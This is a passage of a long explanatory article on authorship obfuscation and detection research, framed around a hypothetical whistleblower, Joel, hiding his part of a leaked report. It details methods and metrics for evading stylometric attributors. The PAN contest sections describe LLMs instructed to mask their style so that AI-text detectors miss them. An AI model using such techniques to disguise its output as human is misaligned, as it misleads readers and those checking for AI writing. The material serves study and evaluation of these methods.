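| Joel's passage | "the" | "of" | "but" | Distance from Marta | Distance from Joel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
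| As he wrote it | −0.5 | −0.8 | 1.0 | 1.83 | **0.47** |
| Moved to the average | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | **1.07** | 1.23 |
| Imitating Marta | 0.8 | 1.0 | −0.7 | **0.23** | 2.07 |

Even the average passage is closer to Marta than to Joel, so a closed-set method would attribute it to her. An open-set method with a limit of 1.0 would attribute it to none of the candidates. In a small office, a defence that protects Joel can therefore make a colleague a suspect.

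*The Case for Being Average* also sets three standards for an obfuscated text. It should be safe (analysis can't reveal the author), sound (it means the same as the original) and sensible (nobody suspects tampering). The paper's method did best on safety in PAN's 2016 contest but lagged on sensibility. Sensibility is harder to achieve in a mixed text, because a reader can compare the altered passage with the unaltered ones beside it.

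### Replacing words and phrases: Mutant-X and ALISON

The methods from 2019 to 2024 are now mainly of historical interest, because current LLMs rewrite more fluently. But the older methods show the choices that anyone designing a method has to make.

Mahmood, Ahmad and colleagues (2019), in *A Girl Has No Name*, presented Mutant-X, which searches for word substitutions in a way that resembles selective breeding:

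1. Make several copies of the document, replacing 5% of the words in each with words of similar meaning.
2. Create further copies by joining the opening of one to the rest of another.
3. Score all the copies and keep the best five.
4. Repeat up to 25 times, stopping early if the attributor names the wrong author.

The score for a copy $x$ is

$$F(x) = \frac{1}{\alpha\, C(x) + (1-\alpha)\,(1 - M(x))}$$

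where $C$ is the attributor's confidence in the true author and $M$ is METEOR, which measures from 0 to 1 how well the words match those of the original, counting synonyms as matches. The weight $\alpha$ sets the balance between privacy and meaning. Suppose one copy has a confidence of 0.6 and a METEOR score of 0.9, and another has 0.4 and 0.6. With the researchers' setting of $\alpha = 0.75$, the copy that hides the author better wins by 2.5 to 2.1. With $\alpha = 0.5$, the more faithful copy wins by 2.9 to 2.5.

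In eight experiments with five or ten authors, Mutant-X lowered attribution accuracy by 12 to 64 percentage points, 37 on average. The average METEOR score was 0.51. Most substitutions were harmless, such as "unattainable" for "impossible", but one changed "fact" to "hunch", which would matter in a leaked report.

Mutant-X needs an attributor to test its copies against, and Joel doesn't know which one the council would use. Mahmood and colleagues tested for this problem by running the finished texts through other attributors.

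| Attributor | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| The one Mutant-X used in its search | 87% | 23% |
| Same features, different algorithm | 90% | 90% |
| Different features, same algorithm | 77% | 63% |
| Different features and algorithm | 63% | 73% |
| Neural network | 73% | 77% |

Judging by the percentages, there were probably only about thirty test documents, so the small rises may be due to chance. But almost all of the protection had gone. The search had found the weak points of one attributor without removing much of the author's style.

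The attributor's wrong answers were also spread unevenly among the other writers. When Mutant-X successfully disguised one author's documents, the attributor assigned 65% of them to a single other writer. It assigned 76% of a second author's disguised documents to that same writer.

In *ALISON*, Xing, Venkatraman and colleagues (2024) replaced whole phrases without needing access to the attributor they wanted to defeat. Their program learns which sequences of parts of speech distinguish an author, such as a verb followed by an article and a noun. It blanks out phrases that fit the most revealing patterns and has the language model BERT fill the gaps from context. In one example, "Help me pick a place to work" became "Help me search for offices to work". The user chooses how many patterns to replace. Replacing more hides the author better but changes the meaning more.

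The program trains on other texts by the same group of candidates. Joel could use his colleagues' reports for this.

Xing and colleagues tested ALISON on blog posts by ten people, using only posts that the attributors had identified correctly. After ALISON changed the posts, the accuracy of three neural attributors fell to 88%, 77% and 31%. ALISON matched or beat seven other methods in nearly every test, but how well it hid Joel would again depend on the attributor.

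The similarity scores, which compare numerical representations of the meaning, were at least 0.95 out of 1, but they are too lenient a measure for a factual document. Xing and colleagues list swaps such as "black" for "white" and "dress" for "shirt", and a short text in which "That is what it is" became "i know what it is" still scored 0.94. BERT could not infer from the context that Joel had counted 212 bicycles, so it would probably change the number if it fell inside a blanked phrase. Mutant-X is safer here because it doesn't change numbers or proper names.

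### Rewriting with a language model under constraints

*JAMDEC* (2024) rewrites text with small models such as GPT-2, which are too weak to paraphrase accurately on their own. To keep the content, the program takes keywords from the original and forces the model to include them. It then generates many versions and filters out the poor ones. How much of the author's style remains depends on the keywords. In Joel's sentence, "212" and "planned" need to stay, but keeping "loads" would preserve one of the clearest signs of his style.

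*StyleRemix* (Fisher, Hallinan and colleagues, 2024) uses small add-on modules to shift a language model's writing along dimensions such as formality or sentiment. The user has to choose the dimensions. Making Joel's draft more formal would remove "loads" and "we'd", but might not change his habit of giving a count before comparing it with the plan.

Shi, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *RL-Finetuned LLMs for Privacy-Preserving Synthetic Rewriting*, make this objection to StyleRemix, that general adjustments may leave an individual's habits in place. Instead of setting dimensions by hand, they trained a model by reinforcement learning. The model, with 3 billion parameters, produces several rewrites of each text, receives a score for each, and gradually learns to write the kind that scores well. The score is a weighted sum of five rewards:

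$$R(y) = \sum_{i=1}^{5} \lambda_i\, r_i(y)$$

Here $y$ is the rewrite. The rewards cover similarity of meaning, similarity of length, correct format, the removal of names and other identifying details, and style. If the original's difference from other texts is more than two standard deviations above the average, the style reward favours a common, neutral style. Otherwise it favours variety. The weights $\lambda_i$ play the same role as $\alpha$ in Mutant-X.

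Shi and colleagues compared their model with StyleRemix and the paraphraser Dipper on reviews written by ten people on each of two websites. BERTScore measures how similar the words of two texts are in context, and 1 is a perfect match.

| | Author F1, Yelp | BERTScore, Yelp | Names kept, Yelp | Author F1, IMDb | BERTScore, IMDb | Names kept, IMDb |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StyleRemix | 0.68 | 0.93 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.94 | 0.82 |
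| Dipper | 0.67 | 0.92 | 0.32 | 0.68 | 0.92 | 0.30 |
| Reward-trained model | 0.51 | 0.92 | 0.08 | 0.49 | 0.92 | 0.08 |

The reward-trained model hid authors best, and its BERTScore fell little even though it kept only about 8% of the names, places and organisations. Some of its advantage may come from removing content that pointed to the author. A restaurant review may still work without names, but a leaked report has to name the station and council it is about. The comparison leaves out the unaltered reviews, so it ranks the methods but doesn't show how much each one reduced attribution.

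### "I Am No One" and the value of a style profile

*I Am No One* (Khan, He and colleagues, 2026) gets similar results without any training. A small LLM, Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters, is prompted to describe the sentence length, vocabulary, tone and punctuation in five samples of a person's writing. It then rewrites a new text to suppress those traits while keeping the meaning. The method assumes nothing about the attributor. Joel could supply the samples from his own files.

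They tested it on blog posts by ten people and Google reviews by nine. The attributors were neural classifiers trained on the original texts. Perplexity measures how unpredictable a text is to a language model, and very high values indicate text that is hard to read.

| Version of the text | Author F1, blogs | Similarity, blogs | Perplexity, blogs | Author F1, reviews | Similarity, reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
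| Original | 0.66 | 1.00 | 41 | 0.77 | 1.00 |
| Rewritten with a style profile | 0.26 | 0.70 | 42 | 0.21 | 0.71 |
| Rewritten in a neutral style, without a profile | 0.24 | 0.69 | 42 | 0.23 | 0.75 |
| Ordinary paraphrase | 0.37 | 0.75 | 56 | 0.29 | 0.79 |
| ALISON | 0.30 | 0.70 | 368 | 0.30 | 0.61 |
| Style profile, with a different LLM (MiniCPM3) | 0.49 | 0.82 | 62 | 0.48 | 0.89 |

The style profile made little difference. Asking the LLM for a neutral style without giving it a profile worked slightly better on blogs and slightly worse on reviews. The choice of LLM mattered much more. MiniCPM3 stayed closer to the original text and hid the author far less. On reviews, a short profile describing only sentence length did as well as a full one, with an F1 of 0.19.

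To compare methods, Khan and colleagues subtract the share of attribution that survives from the share of meaning that survives:

$$\gamma = \frac{S_{\text{rewritten}}}{S_{\text{original}}} - \frac{A_{\text{rewritten}}}{A_{\text{original}}}$$

$S$ is similarity and $A$ is the author F1. On the blogs, the style profile scores $0.70 - 0.39 = 0.31$. A method that adds heavy random noise to the model's word choices scores 0.25, almost the same as ALISON's 0.26, although its output has a perplexity of about 17,000 and is close to gibberish. Khan and colleagues therefore use a second version of the formula that also penalises a loss of fluency. Joel would also need to check the facts.

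Khan and colleagues acknowledge that a low F1 can reflect lost content as well as hidden style. In their own example, a blogger's "interesting article on human stupidity" became a piece about "human behavior patterns", which is politer but means something else. The rewritten texts also kept some clue to their authors, since they scored above the 0.10 or so that guessing among ten authors would give. Attribution on the reviews recovered to 0.35 when the classifier had trained on rewritten text, and *A Girl Has A Name, And It's ... Adversarial Authorship Attribution for Deobfuscation* (2022) reports a fuller recovery against older methods.

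### Why small clues add up

Many rewritten texts together can identify their author even if each one reveals almost nothing. Suppose each of Joel's rewritten forum posts is only 1.2 times as likely to have come from him as from somebody else. If the posts are independent evidence, sixteen of them together favour him by $1.2^{16}$, or about 18 to 1.

*Aggregation-Aware Synthetic Text Generation Against Authorship Re-Identification* (Ma, Squicciarini and Rajtmajer, 2026) cites an earlier experiment with unaltered Reddit comments. An attributor's top eight guesses included the right person 2% of the time when it was given one comment, and 93% of the time when it was given sixteen comments by the same person. Most obfuscation methods rewrite each text separately and don't account for the greater risk of identification from several texts together.

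Ma and colleagues' method, AAST, chooses rewrites for a whole collection of posts together:

1. A model turns each post into several shorter, less specific versions, and the program picks one.
2. An LLM writes several new posts from that version, in different styles.
3. The program discards the half whose style is closest to the original.
4. It picks one of the remaining candidates for each post, judging how the whole collection would look with it included.

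For the last step, the program divides a person's posts into two bundles, as an attacker might when trying to link two accounts. It gives each candidate $c$ a cost:

$$L(c) = \alpha\, s_{\text{partner}}(c) - (1-\alpha)\, s_{\text{crowd}}(c)$$

$s_{\text{partner}}$ is the similarity between the bundle containing $c$ and the same person's other bundle, and $s_{\text{crowd}}$ is the similarity between the bundle containing $c$ and the nearest bundles by other people. The best candidates have the lowest scores, because they make the bundle less like the person's other bundle and more like other people's. If $\alpha$ is 0.5, a candidate with $s_{\text{partner}} = 0.70$ and $s_{\text{crowd}} = 0.50$ scores 0.10, while one with 0.60 and 0.56 scores 0.02 and is better. Among candidates with nearly equal scores, the program picks the one whose short letter sequences least resemble those in the person's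 other bundle.

The tests used Reddit posts about financial hardship and an older collection of blogs, with 250 people in each. An attacker received one bundle of posts and tried to find the other bundle by the same person among those of all 250 people. On Reddit, with a single post per bundle, the right person was among the attacker's top eight guesses 2.9% of the time when AAST was used, close to the 3.2% expected from random guessing. The table shows the results with sixteen posts per bundle. KiP is a 2024 method that, like Shi and colleagues' model, is trained with rewards for protecting privacy and preserving meaning.

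| Method | Reddit: average of 1/rank of the right person | Reddit: AUC for "same person or not?" | Blogs: right person in top eight | Blogs: AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KiP | 0.93 | 0.93 | 94% | 0.85 |
| JAMDEC | 0.55 | 0.81 | 84% | 0.73 |
| AAST, better of two versions | 0.40 | 0.64 | 61% | 0.69 |

An average rank of 1 would mean the attacker always ranked the right person first, and an AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. AAST protected people best, but in most cases the attacker's list of eight still included the right blogger. Ma and colleagues say their method reduces risk but does not guarantee anonymity.

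AAST selects candidates using the same kind of neural representation as the main attacker, which could make its results look better than they should. Ma and colleagues therefore also tried a simple stylometric attack that was not used in the selection. On Reddit, this attack had an AUC of 0.72 against AAST, 0.84 against KiP and 0.90 against JAMDEC. When they removed only the joint selection, attribution became easier as the bundles grew, while the scores for meaning barely changed. This is good evidence that choosing the rewrites together adds protection beyond rewriting alone.

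In the examples that Ma and colleagues inspected, KiP kept many details but stayed close to the original wording, JAMDEC often lost the main point, and AAST kept the central events. However, AAST first makes each post less specific, so it could blur the dates and counts that make a leaked report valuable.

### A contributor with several passages

If Joel wrote five scattered passages of the parking report, those passages are a bundle too. The council might guess from his job that one person wrote everything about the counts, and then pool the five passages as Dauber and colleagues pooled wiki contributions. Joel needs to check all five together, because rewriting each one until it looks safe by itself would repeat the mistake that Ma and colleagues describe.

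He can't simply copy AAST, though. Making his passages less like one another would make the report look as if it had more authors than it does, and draw attention to where his passages begin and end. Making them more like the surrounding text would make the report smoother, but Marta wrote that text, so his passages might be attributed to her. Ma and colleagues warn that their method could cause an attacker to mistake one person for another, and advise extra safeguards where the group of possible authors is small, as it is in a two-person report.

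Joel is also worse off than the Reddit users because his old reports already exist, unaltered, under his name, whereas both bundles in the Reddit and blog tests contained rewritten text. Ma and colleagues came closer to Joel's situation by matching 500 journalists' rewritten tweets with their original articles. The right journalist was in the top eight for 5% to 6% of the tweets or bundles rewritten by AAST's better version, 7% to 8% for JAMDEC and 13% to 15% for KiP. But tweets and articles differ greatly in style, which made the attacker's job harder, while Joel's old reports belong to the same genre as the leaked one.

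One circumstance helps him. The council would first have to find his passages, and any misplaced boundary would blur the evidence against him.

### Exchanging a person's traces for a model's

Mutant-X keeps most of an author's sentences, but an LLM that rewrites a passage replaces nearly all of the wording. On the blogs, Khan and colleagues measured the overlap in short word sequences between the original and rewritten text with BLEU, a score from 0 to 1, and got 0.02. The new wording reflects the model's habits, so an attributor may attribute the text to an LLM instead of Joel, as happened with ChatGPT's paraphrases in Tripto and colleagues' experiment.

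This drift towards the model's style can help hide everyone who wrote a report, as Desai and colleagues' results on AI-written peer reviews suggest. It probably also makes joint work read as if one person wrote it, because Marta's and Joel's sentences both become more like the model's.

The exchange works badly if Joel has only his own section rewritten. The council may then notice that a human wrote the background section and an AI wrote the counts, since that difference is easier to detect than the difference between two colleagues' writing. If it could also rule out Marta, it would know to ask Joel. Rewriting the whole report avoids this, but Marta also loses her own wording.

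If the council forbids the use of LLMs, the traces a model leaves in the report are a new risk for Joel. They may also make a journalist wonder whether an LLM invented the report. And if Joel pastes the report into an online chatbot, the company that runs it receives a copy of the leak. The translation software in Wang's example avoids this by running on the writer's own computer, where a model as small as the one Khan and colleagues used can also run.

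The exchange also leaves the facts in place. Khan and colleagues suspect that their classifiers still recognised some authors by content. If Joel was the only one who knew that it rained on four days of the trial, the sentence about the rain points to him in any style. Removing it would protect him but might weaken his argument.

The same kinds of rewriting can also make AI text harder to detect, which is mainly a question of honesty, not privacy.

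### Experiments on texts with several authors

There seem to be almost no experiments on hiding who wrote a joint text. Wang notes that researchers have seldom studied even how to attribute such texts, perhaps because the contributors are hard to separate. Venkatraman's doctoral thesis, *Text Authorship in the Age of Large Language Models* (2024), covers hiding authorship in a chapter on ALISON and joint texts in a chapter on CollabStory, the collection of stories by up to five LLMs. But all four tasks on the stories involve finding or counting authors, not hiding them. Ma and colleagues studied several texts by one person, not a single text by several people like the parking report.

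The figures for the methods above therefore come from single-author texts and may not apply to passages. A short passage gives an attributor less text to analyse, which helps Joel. It also gives the rewriting model less context, so the model may change the meaning more often.

An experiment could start from documents with a revision history, such as wiki articles, and rewrite only one contributor's passages. The researchers would have to check whether an attributor still identifies that contributor, whether it now attributes the passages to another contributor, and whether a boundary finder locates the passages more easily than before. They would also have to compare the facts with the original, since the meaning can change even when the similarity score is 0.94.

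## Testing whether the authorship is really hidden

Joel rewrites his section of the parking report with an LLM, reads it and no longer recognises his own writing. That is a weak test, because the council can compare the text with his old reports and may guess that somebody has reworked it. PAN's obfuscation contests in the late 2010s judged whether rewritten texts were safe, sound and sensible (natural enough that nobody suspects tampering). *The Case for Being Average* uses the same three criteria.

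Each criterion is easy to meet if the other two are ignored. An unchanged text is sound and sensible but doesn't hide who wrote it, while replacing the text with a page from a cookery book would hide Joel's authorship but lose the meaning. A fair test therefore checks all three criteria on the same rewritten texts.

### How the measures mislead

Researchers measure safety by running an attributor on the texts before and after rewriting. The result depends on the attributor. In the Mutant-X experiments, nearly all the protection vanished against attributors that the search had not used.

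PAN graded the rewritten texts for soundness. *A Girl Has A Name, And It's* (Zhai, Rusert and colleagues, 2022) reports that DS-PAN, a rule-based program that simplifies sentences, was one of the few entries to earn the grades "passable" and even "correct". Reading every text takes time, so most papers use an automatic score instead. Some scores count shared words, and these can rank a false rewrite above an accurate one. Joel's draft was "We counted 212 bikes on the Tuesday, which is loads more than we'd planned for." If a program changes only 212 to 221, the new sentence is wrong but keeps 14 of the draft's 15 words, or 93%. The accurate version, "On Tuesday, we recorded 212 bicycles, well above the planned figure," shares 6 of its 11 words with the draft, or 8 (73%) if the score accepts "bicycles" and "recorded" as synonyms.

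In an example from Zhai and colleagues, most readers would prefer DS-PAN's output to Mutant-X's, even though Mutant-X looks sounder by average METEOR score (0.46 against 0.38). Where a blogger had written about discovering that librarians are very networked, DS-PAN produced "We've found librarians are extremely networked", and Mutant-X produced "we suffer detect bibliothec are really network". These are only sample sentences and may not be typical of either program.

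Perplexity, the usual automatic measure of natural writing, is an average, so one garbled sentence in a long text barely changes it. Predictable wording also gets a good score, even though AI-text detectors treat it as a sign of machine writing. An LLM's rewrite can therefore score as fluent and still fail the third criterion because a detector flags it.

### The success rate

The simplest way to express safety as a number is the success rate, the share of correctly attributed texts that the attributor gets wrong after rewriting:

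$$\text{success rate} = \frac{\text{right before rewriting, wrong afterwards}}{\text{right before rewriting}}$$

Suppose an attributor examines 100 texts and names the right author for 90. After rewriting, it still names the right author for 27 of those 90 but gets the other 63 wrong, so the rewriting has a success rate of 63/90, or 70%. The calculation excludes the ten texts the attributor got wrong at the start, because rewriting did not cause those errors.

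Now suppose the analyst retrains the attributor on rewritten texts, and it identifies the right author for 63 of the same 90. Only 27 remain hidden, so the success rate falls to 27/90, or 30%, even though the rewritten texts have not changed. A paper that reports only the 70% has measured how well its method works against an analyst who does not know the method exists.

Many papers give only the accuracy before and after rewriting, which is not enough to calculate the success rate exactly. If the attributor also gets five of the ten excluded texts right after rewriting, its accuracy afterwards is 32%, and the relative drop is (90 − 32)/90, or 64%. The relative drop can be lower than the success rate but never higher.

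The success rate of perfect hiding also depends on the number of candidates. An attributor with no clues left can only guess, so it is wrong about 90% of the time with ten candidates and about 50% of the time with two. If Joel's method had a 70% success rate when Marta was the only other candidate, the attributor would be naming Marta for 70% of his texts, and an analyst who noticed this could reverse its answers.

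### Training an attributor on disguised texts

Zhai and colleagues tested how much protection remains when the analyst knows about the rewriting. They took 100 posts by each of 15 bloggers and used 80 from each for training and 20 for testing. The attributor was a set of 50 decision trees that used stylometric counts. They retrained it on posts that had been through an obfuscator but were still labeled with their true authors' names, so that the attributor learned which writing habits remain after obfuscation. The council could do the same with Joel's and Marta's old reports.

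The table shows the percentage of the 300 test posts that each version attributed correctly. Guessing would get 6.7%.

| Attributor trained on | Original posts | After DS-PAN | After Mutant-X |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original posts | 76.7 | 50.7 | 44.3 |
| DS-PAN's output | 57.3 | 68.6 | 57.3 |
| Mutant-X's output | 72.0 | 48.5 | 75.7 |
| Output of both | 68.3 | 63.9 | 69.0 |
| Output of both, and original posts | 66.3 | 61.2 | 68.8 |

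Obfuscation lowered attribution accuracy from 76.7% to an average of 47.5%. Training the attribution model on the output of both obfuscation programs raised accuracy to 66.4%. An analyst who knew that the writer had used Mutant-X could attribute 75.7% of the disguised posts correctly, which reduced the relative drop in accuracy caused by Mutant-X from 42% to about 1%.

The analyst loses much of this gain by training the attributor on the wrong program's output. Training on DS-PAN's output raised accuracy on Mutant-X's posts from 44.3% to 57.3%, but after training on Mutant-X's output, accuracy on DS-PAN's posts was slightly lower than with no retraining (48.5% against 50.7%). This difference of about seven posts could be chance, but it is a reason to doubt the researchers' conclusion that training on disguised texts always tends to help.

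Accuracy also varied widely between people, which the averages don't show. After DS-PAN had altered their posts, the attributor identified one blogger every time, whether or not it had been retrained on DS-PAN's output. Another blogger was hard to identify throughout, with accuracy never above 35%. For a third, retraining raised accuracy from 45% to 80%. Someone in Joel's position cares about his own rate, which is hard to predict from a method's average.

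The last two rows of the table show that an attributor retrained on disguised posts does 8 to 10 percentage points worse on ordinary ones. It would be better for the analyst to find out whether a text has been through an obfuscator before choosing an attributor.

### Detecting that somebody has disguised a text

Mahmood, Shafiq and Srinivasan (2020), in *A Girl Has A Name*, had already shown that this was possible for the obfuscators of the time. Their idea was that swapping words makes a text less smooth, because the replacements fit their surroundings less well than the originals did. The detector works in three steps:

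1. A language model, BERT or GPT-2, estimates how likely each word is in its context.
2. The program summarises these estimates for the whole text, either as the share of words in each range of likelihood or as a plotted curve from the likeliest word to the least likely.
3. A classifier, trained on original and obfuscated texts, decides which kind of text the summary resembles.

When the program drew a curve, a neural network built to recognise photographs processed it as an image. This was more reliable than counting words in ranges.

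The researchers combined different language models, summaries and classifiers into 160 detectors. They ran DS-PAN, Mutant-X and a third program, which pushes a text's style towards the average, on essays and blog posts by ten people. They trained the detectors on texts by five of these people and tested them on texts by the other five. Between 85% and 90% of the texts were unaltered, because the researchers assumed that most writers do not use obfuscators.

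The best detectors reached an F1 of 0.92 on the essays and 0.77 on the blog posts. When the researchers kept only the obfuscated texts that had fooled an attributor, F1 rose to 0.95 and 0.83. The average over the four tests was 0.87. Mahmood and colleagues had expected the increase because a text that has changed enough to mislead an attributor has probably lost more of its smoothness. A writer who succeeds on the first criterion may therefore do worse on the third.

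The 0.87 is somewhat inflated because it uses the best of the 160 detectors for each test, chosen by the score on that same test. Half of the 160 had an F1 above 0.72. Results also varied by program. On the essays, the average error rate was 7% for texts from DS-PAN and 72% for those from Mutant-X, so the detectors usually missed Mutant-X's texts.

Even a good detector could produce mostly false flags if few people disguised their writing. On the blog posts, the best one found 71% of the obfuscated texts, and 85% of its flags were correct, which works out to about 1.8% of the original posts being wrongly flagged. If only 100 of 10,000 posts were obfuscated, it would find about 71 of them and wrongly flag about 180 others, so nearly three out of four flags would be false.

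### The same attacks on rewriting by LLMs

Both studies used programs that swapped words and applied rules, and much of the output looked odd. An LLM doesn't leave that kind of trace. Its text is usually smoother than a person's, so an analyst would look for wording that is too predictable.

That search can succeed, since RACE recognised most of the human texts that an LLM had polished. But it did much worse in unfamiliar genres, and polishing is a milder change than trying to hide the author. A flag is also weaker evidence of an attempt to hide than it was in 2020. Few people had a reason to use Mutant-X unless they wanted to hide, but people now ask chatbots to edit their writing all the time. The council could conclude that an LLM had rewritten the section on the counts and still not know whether Joel wanted to disguise himself or just correct his punctuation.

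Khan and colleagues' experiment with Google reviews comes closest to a modern test of retraining. Retraining recovered only about a quarter of the F1 lost to rewriting, compared with about two-thirds of the lost accuracy in Zhai and colleagues' test. This suggests that LLMs remove more of an author's style than word swapping does. However, the writers, attributors and measures all differed, and some of the protection may have come from reducing soundness.

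Nobody seems to have run both attacks on the same set of LLM rewrites. An analyst would also have to guess which LLM and which instructions the writer had used, from far more possibilities than the two programs in the 2022 study. That study's results for the wrong program suggest that a bad guess could remove much of the benefit.

### When the author in hiding is an LLM

Many more results exist for a related problem, in which an LLM tries to hide that it wrote a text. In PAN's Voight-Kampff contest, programs classify texts as written by a person or an AI.

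For 2025, Bevendorff and colleagues collected news articles, passages from nineteenth-century novels and short essays. In some essays, volunteers described their neighbourhood while trying to hide their own style. An LLM summarised each essay and turned the writer's habits into instructions, such as using very short sentences. Fourteen LLMs then wrote new texts from the summaries and instructions. For the neighbourhood essays, the organisers also told these LLMs to mask their own style. Some of the test texts came from more unusual requests, such as writing like a seven-year-old.

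Twenty-four teams entered. Their programs gave each text a score from 0 (human) to 1 (AI), or exactly 0.5 if undecided. The organisers ranked the teams by the average of AUROC, F1 and three other measures:

- **Brier score**, which rewards scores close to the truth, so that a confident mistake costs more than a hesitant one.
- **C@1**, a form of accuracy that credits an undecided text with the program's average accuracy.
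- **F0.5u**, a relative of F1 that gives precision more weight and counts an undecided AI text as missed.

| Entry | Mean score | Human texts flagged as AI | AI texts missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First place, a fine-tuned Qwen3-14B | 0.989 | 0.6% | 1.8% |
| Third place, two neural models combined | 0.928 | 0.5% | 12.0% |
| Baseline that counts words and phrases | 0.922 | 10.6% | 9.3% |
| 21st place | 0.870 | 100% | 0% |
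| Baseline that compares the predictions of two language models | 0.863 | 26.3% | 17.3% |

The mean score is a poor guide to how often a program mistakes human texts for AI. The third-placed entry and the first baseline differ by only 0.006 in mean score, but the baseline wrongly flagged about twenty times as many human texts. The entry in 21st place labelled every human text as AI and still ranked above the other baseline. AI texts outnumbered human ones, and two parts of the test contained only AI texts, so a program that always answered "AI" would have been right most of the time. PAN listed the false positive rates for reference but left them out of the ranking.

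Some instructions to change a model's style made detection harder. The seven-year-old's style got past most detectors, and an unusual word order had a moderate effect. Alliteration, a more random choice of words and a list of irrelevant words in the prompt made no significant difference. None of these instructions affected the winning detector. It missed 42% of the texts that the paraphraser Dipper had reworked, but Dipper had filled many of them with repeated spaces and punctuation, and some had collapsed into random characters. Dipper was the best method in the contest at evading detection, but hardly anyone would want to publish its output.

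Most detectors still classified essays as human-written when the writers had tried to hide their style. The test had only 72 such essays, and their writers had no reason to avoid sounding like a machine because LLMs did not exist yet. This is a modest argument for someone like Joel to rewrite by hand. However, Mahmood and colleagues cite work from 2012 that detected deliberately obscured writing from its style, on the theory that people who try to obscure their writing tend to write in similar ways.

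In a companion contest, teams tried to produce AI texts that the PAN entries would fail to detect. On average, the entries missed the most successful set of 22 texts 62.5% of the time, though the winning detector did well on this material too. Retraining undid most of the advantage within a year, as it had for Mutant-X. *UTS at ELOQUENT 2026 Voight-Kampff* (Galat and Rizoiu, 2026) found that the best method of 2025 evaded a retrained detector at most 2.5% of the time in the main test, but some styles new to the detector still evaded it 64% to 80% of the time.

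The 2026 contest again used LLMs instructed to disguise themselves, this time by imitating a particular human author. PAN's *Voight-Kampff Generative AI Detection 2026* (2026) warned entrants to expect "new models or unknown obfuscations" in the test. The same word-counting baseline scored 0.978 on the practice texts, where it flagged 66 of 1,277 human texts, or 5.2%. Its 2025 result, 0.922 with 10.6% of human texts flagged, shows that practice scores are a weak guide to test performance.

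Thorat (2026), in *Team DACTYL at PAN 2026*, took second place with a mean of 0.974. He trained small classifiers on several collections and had them vote on which texts to keep. A text was more likely to be removed if the classifiers were confident but wrong about it. Two large networks trained on the remaining texts scored 0.96 and 0.882, a wide gap for models with the same training data. Thorat suspects that many collections contain accidental clues, since a network with only 4 million parameters did nearly as well as much larger ones on a popular benchmark. *Writerslogic at PAN 2026* came seventh with a mean of 0.887. Its AUROC was 0.891, although the same system had scored 0.979 on the 2025 test texts.

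These results show how well detectors recognise text that an LLM wrote from a summary. Joel's LLM would start from his full draft and keep its facts, so every sentence of its output would have a human source. PAN tested that kind of text in its 2025 collaboration subtask, and the detectors did far worse.

### What a mixed text adds

All these tests treat each text as the work of one author, so the claims below about mixed texts are inferences from them, not experimental results.

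If an LLM rewrites only Joel's section, the contrast with Marta's may expose it, and the change-point statistic shows how sharp that contrast could be. Suppose Marta's 18 sentences have an average detection score of 0.2 and Joel's 12 have 0.4. The unweighted change-point statistic for a cut between them is

$$\sqrt{\frac{18 \times 12}{30}} \times (0.4 - 0.2) \approx 0.54$$

If an LLM rewrites Joel's sentences and their average rises to 1.4, the statistic becomes 3.22, six times as large. But the danger depends on the analyst's tools, because boundary finders miss many short AI passages.

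The untouched passages also make the third criterion harder to meet. Marta's background section has the same subject, genre and date as the section on the counts, so a rewrite of the counts section may look odd beside hers even if it would pass as ordinary prose on its own.

The success rate for single passages can overstate how well an author is hidden, because one recognisable passage may be enough to identify them. If Joel wrote five passages, each with a 70% chance of staying hidden, the chance that all five do is $0.7^5$, or about 17%. If retraining the attributor lowers each passage's chance to 30%, the chance for all five falls to about 1 in 400. These figures assume that the attributor's mistakes are independent, which they probably aren't, since the passages share an author and a rewriting method. His real chances may therefore be better.

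Scores for whole documents have the opposite bias and make a method look better than it is. If the rewritten section scores only 0.70 for similarity in meaning to the original and Marta's 18 sentences are unchanged, the average over all 30 sentences is 0.88. Averaging can also hide a badly garbled passage in a fluency score. An evaluation of a mixed text would have to score the altered passages separately.

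Finally, a rewrite that preserves the meaning can be traced to its source. In PAN's 2025 plagiarism task, LLM-written paragraphs replaced parts of genuine papers, and Bevendorff and colleagues report that simple comparisons of meaning found them relatively easily. The programs had the source documents, so they were matching content rather than detecting a change of style. If the council has an earlier draft with Joel's name on the section about the counts, it can match each rewritten paragraph to the original, and a more faithful rewrite will be easier to match.

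## Deciding what a result shows about a particular text

Suppose the council bans LLMs, and a detector flags one sentence of the parking report as AI writing. The manager has to decide whether to question Marta and Joel. A teacher with a flagged essay or an editor with a flagged manuscript faces the same kind of decision. The detector's published accuracy was measured on a test collection. The chance that this flag is right also depends on how many sentences the detector checked, how common AI writing is in the council's reports, and how closely the report resembles the test texts.

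### False flags add up

Suppose the detector wrongly flags 2% of human sentences instead of the 1% in the earlier example. If its errors are independent, the chance that it flags at least one sentence in a forty-sentence report written entirely by humans rises from about 33% to $1 - 0.98^{40}$, or about 55%. If the manager acts only when at least three sentences are flagged, the chance of acting on such a report is about 5%.

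Errors are rarely independent, though, because a writer's habits run through the whole text. In an extreme case, the 2% could come entirely from 5% of writers, with the detector flagging 40% of their sentences. Then 5% of human reports would contain about sixteen false flags each, and the three-sentence rule would not protect their writers.

*AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) notes that applicants submit several essays each, so the chance of a false flag is higher per applicant than per essay. GPTZero and Pangram rarely labeled a human essay "AI". But GPTZero's false positive rate rose about tenfold when the researchers also counted "mixed" labels and accepted low-confidence results. This is a problem for anyone judging shared documents, because "mixed" is the correct label for many of them.

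### How common AI writing is

Suppose a teacher has 1,000 essays, of which 100 contain AI passages. The detector catches 80% of these and wrongly flags 3% of the other 900. It flags 107 essays in total, and 27 of those flags, or about 25%, are false. With the same detector, that share would be much higher if fewer of the essays contained AI passages.

| Essays with AI passages | Correct flags | False flags | Share of flags that are false |
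|---|---|---|---|
| 20 of 1,000 | 16 | 29 | 65% |
| 100 of 1,000 | 80 | 27 | 25% |
| 300 of 1,000 | 240 | 21 | 8% |

The teacher doesn't know which row applies and can only try a range of plausible ones. A second detector helps less than it seems to, because detectors that respond to the same features of a text often make the same mistake.

### When benchmark scores stop applying

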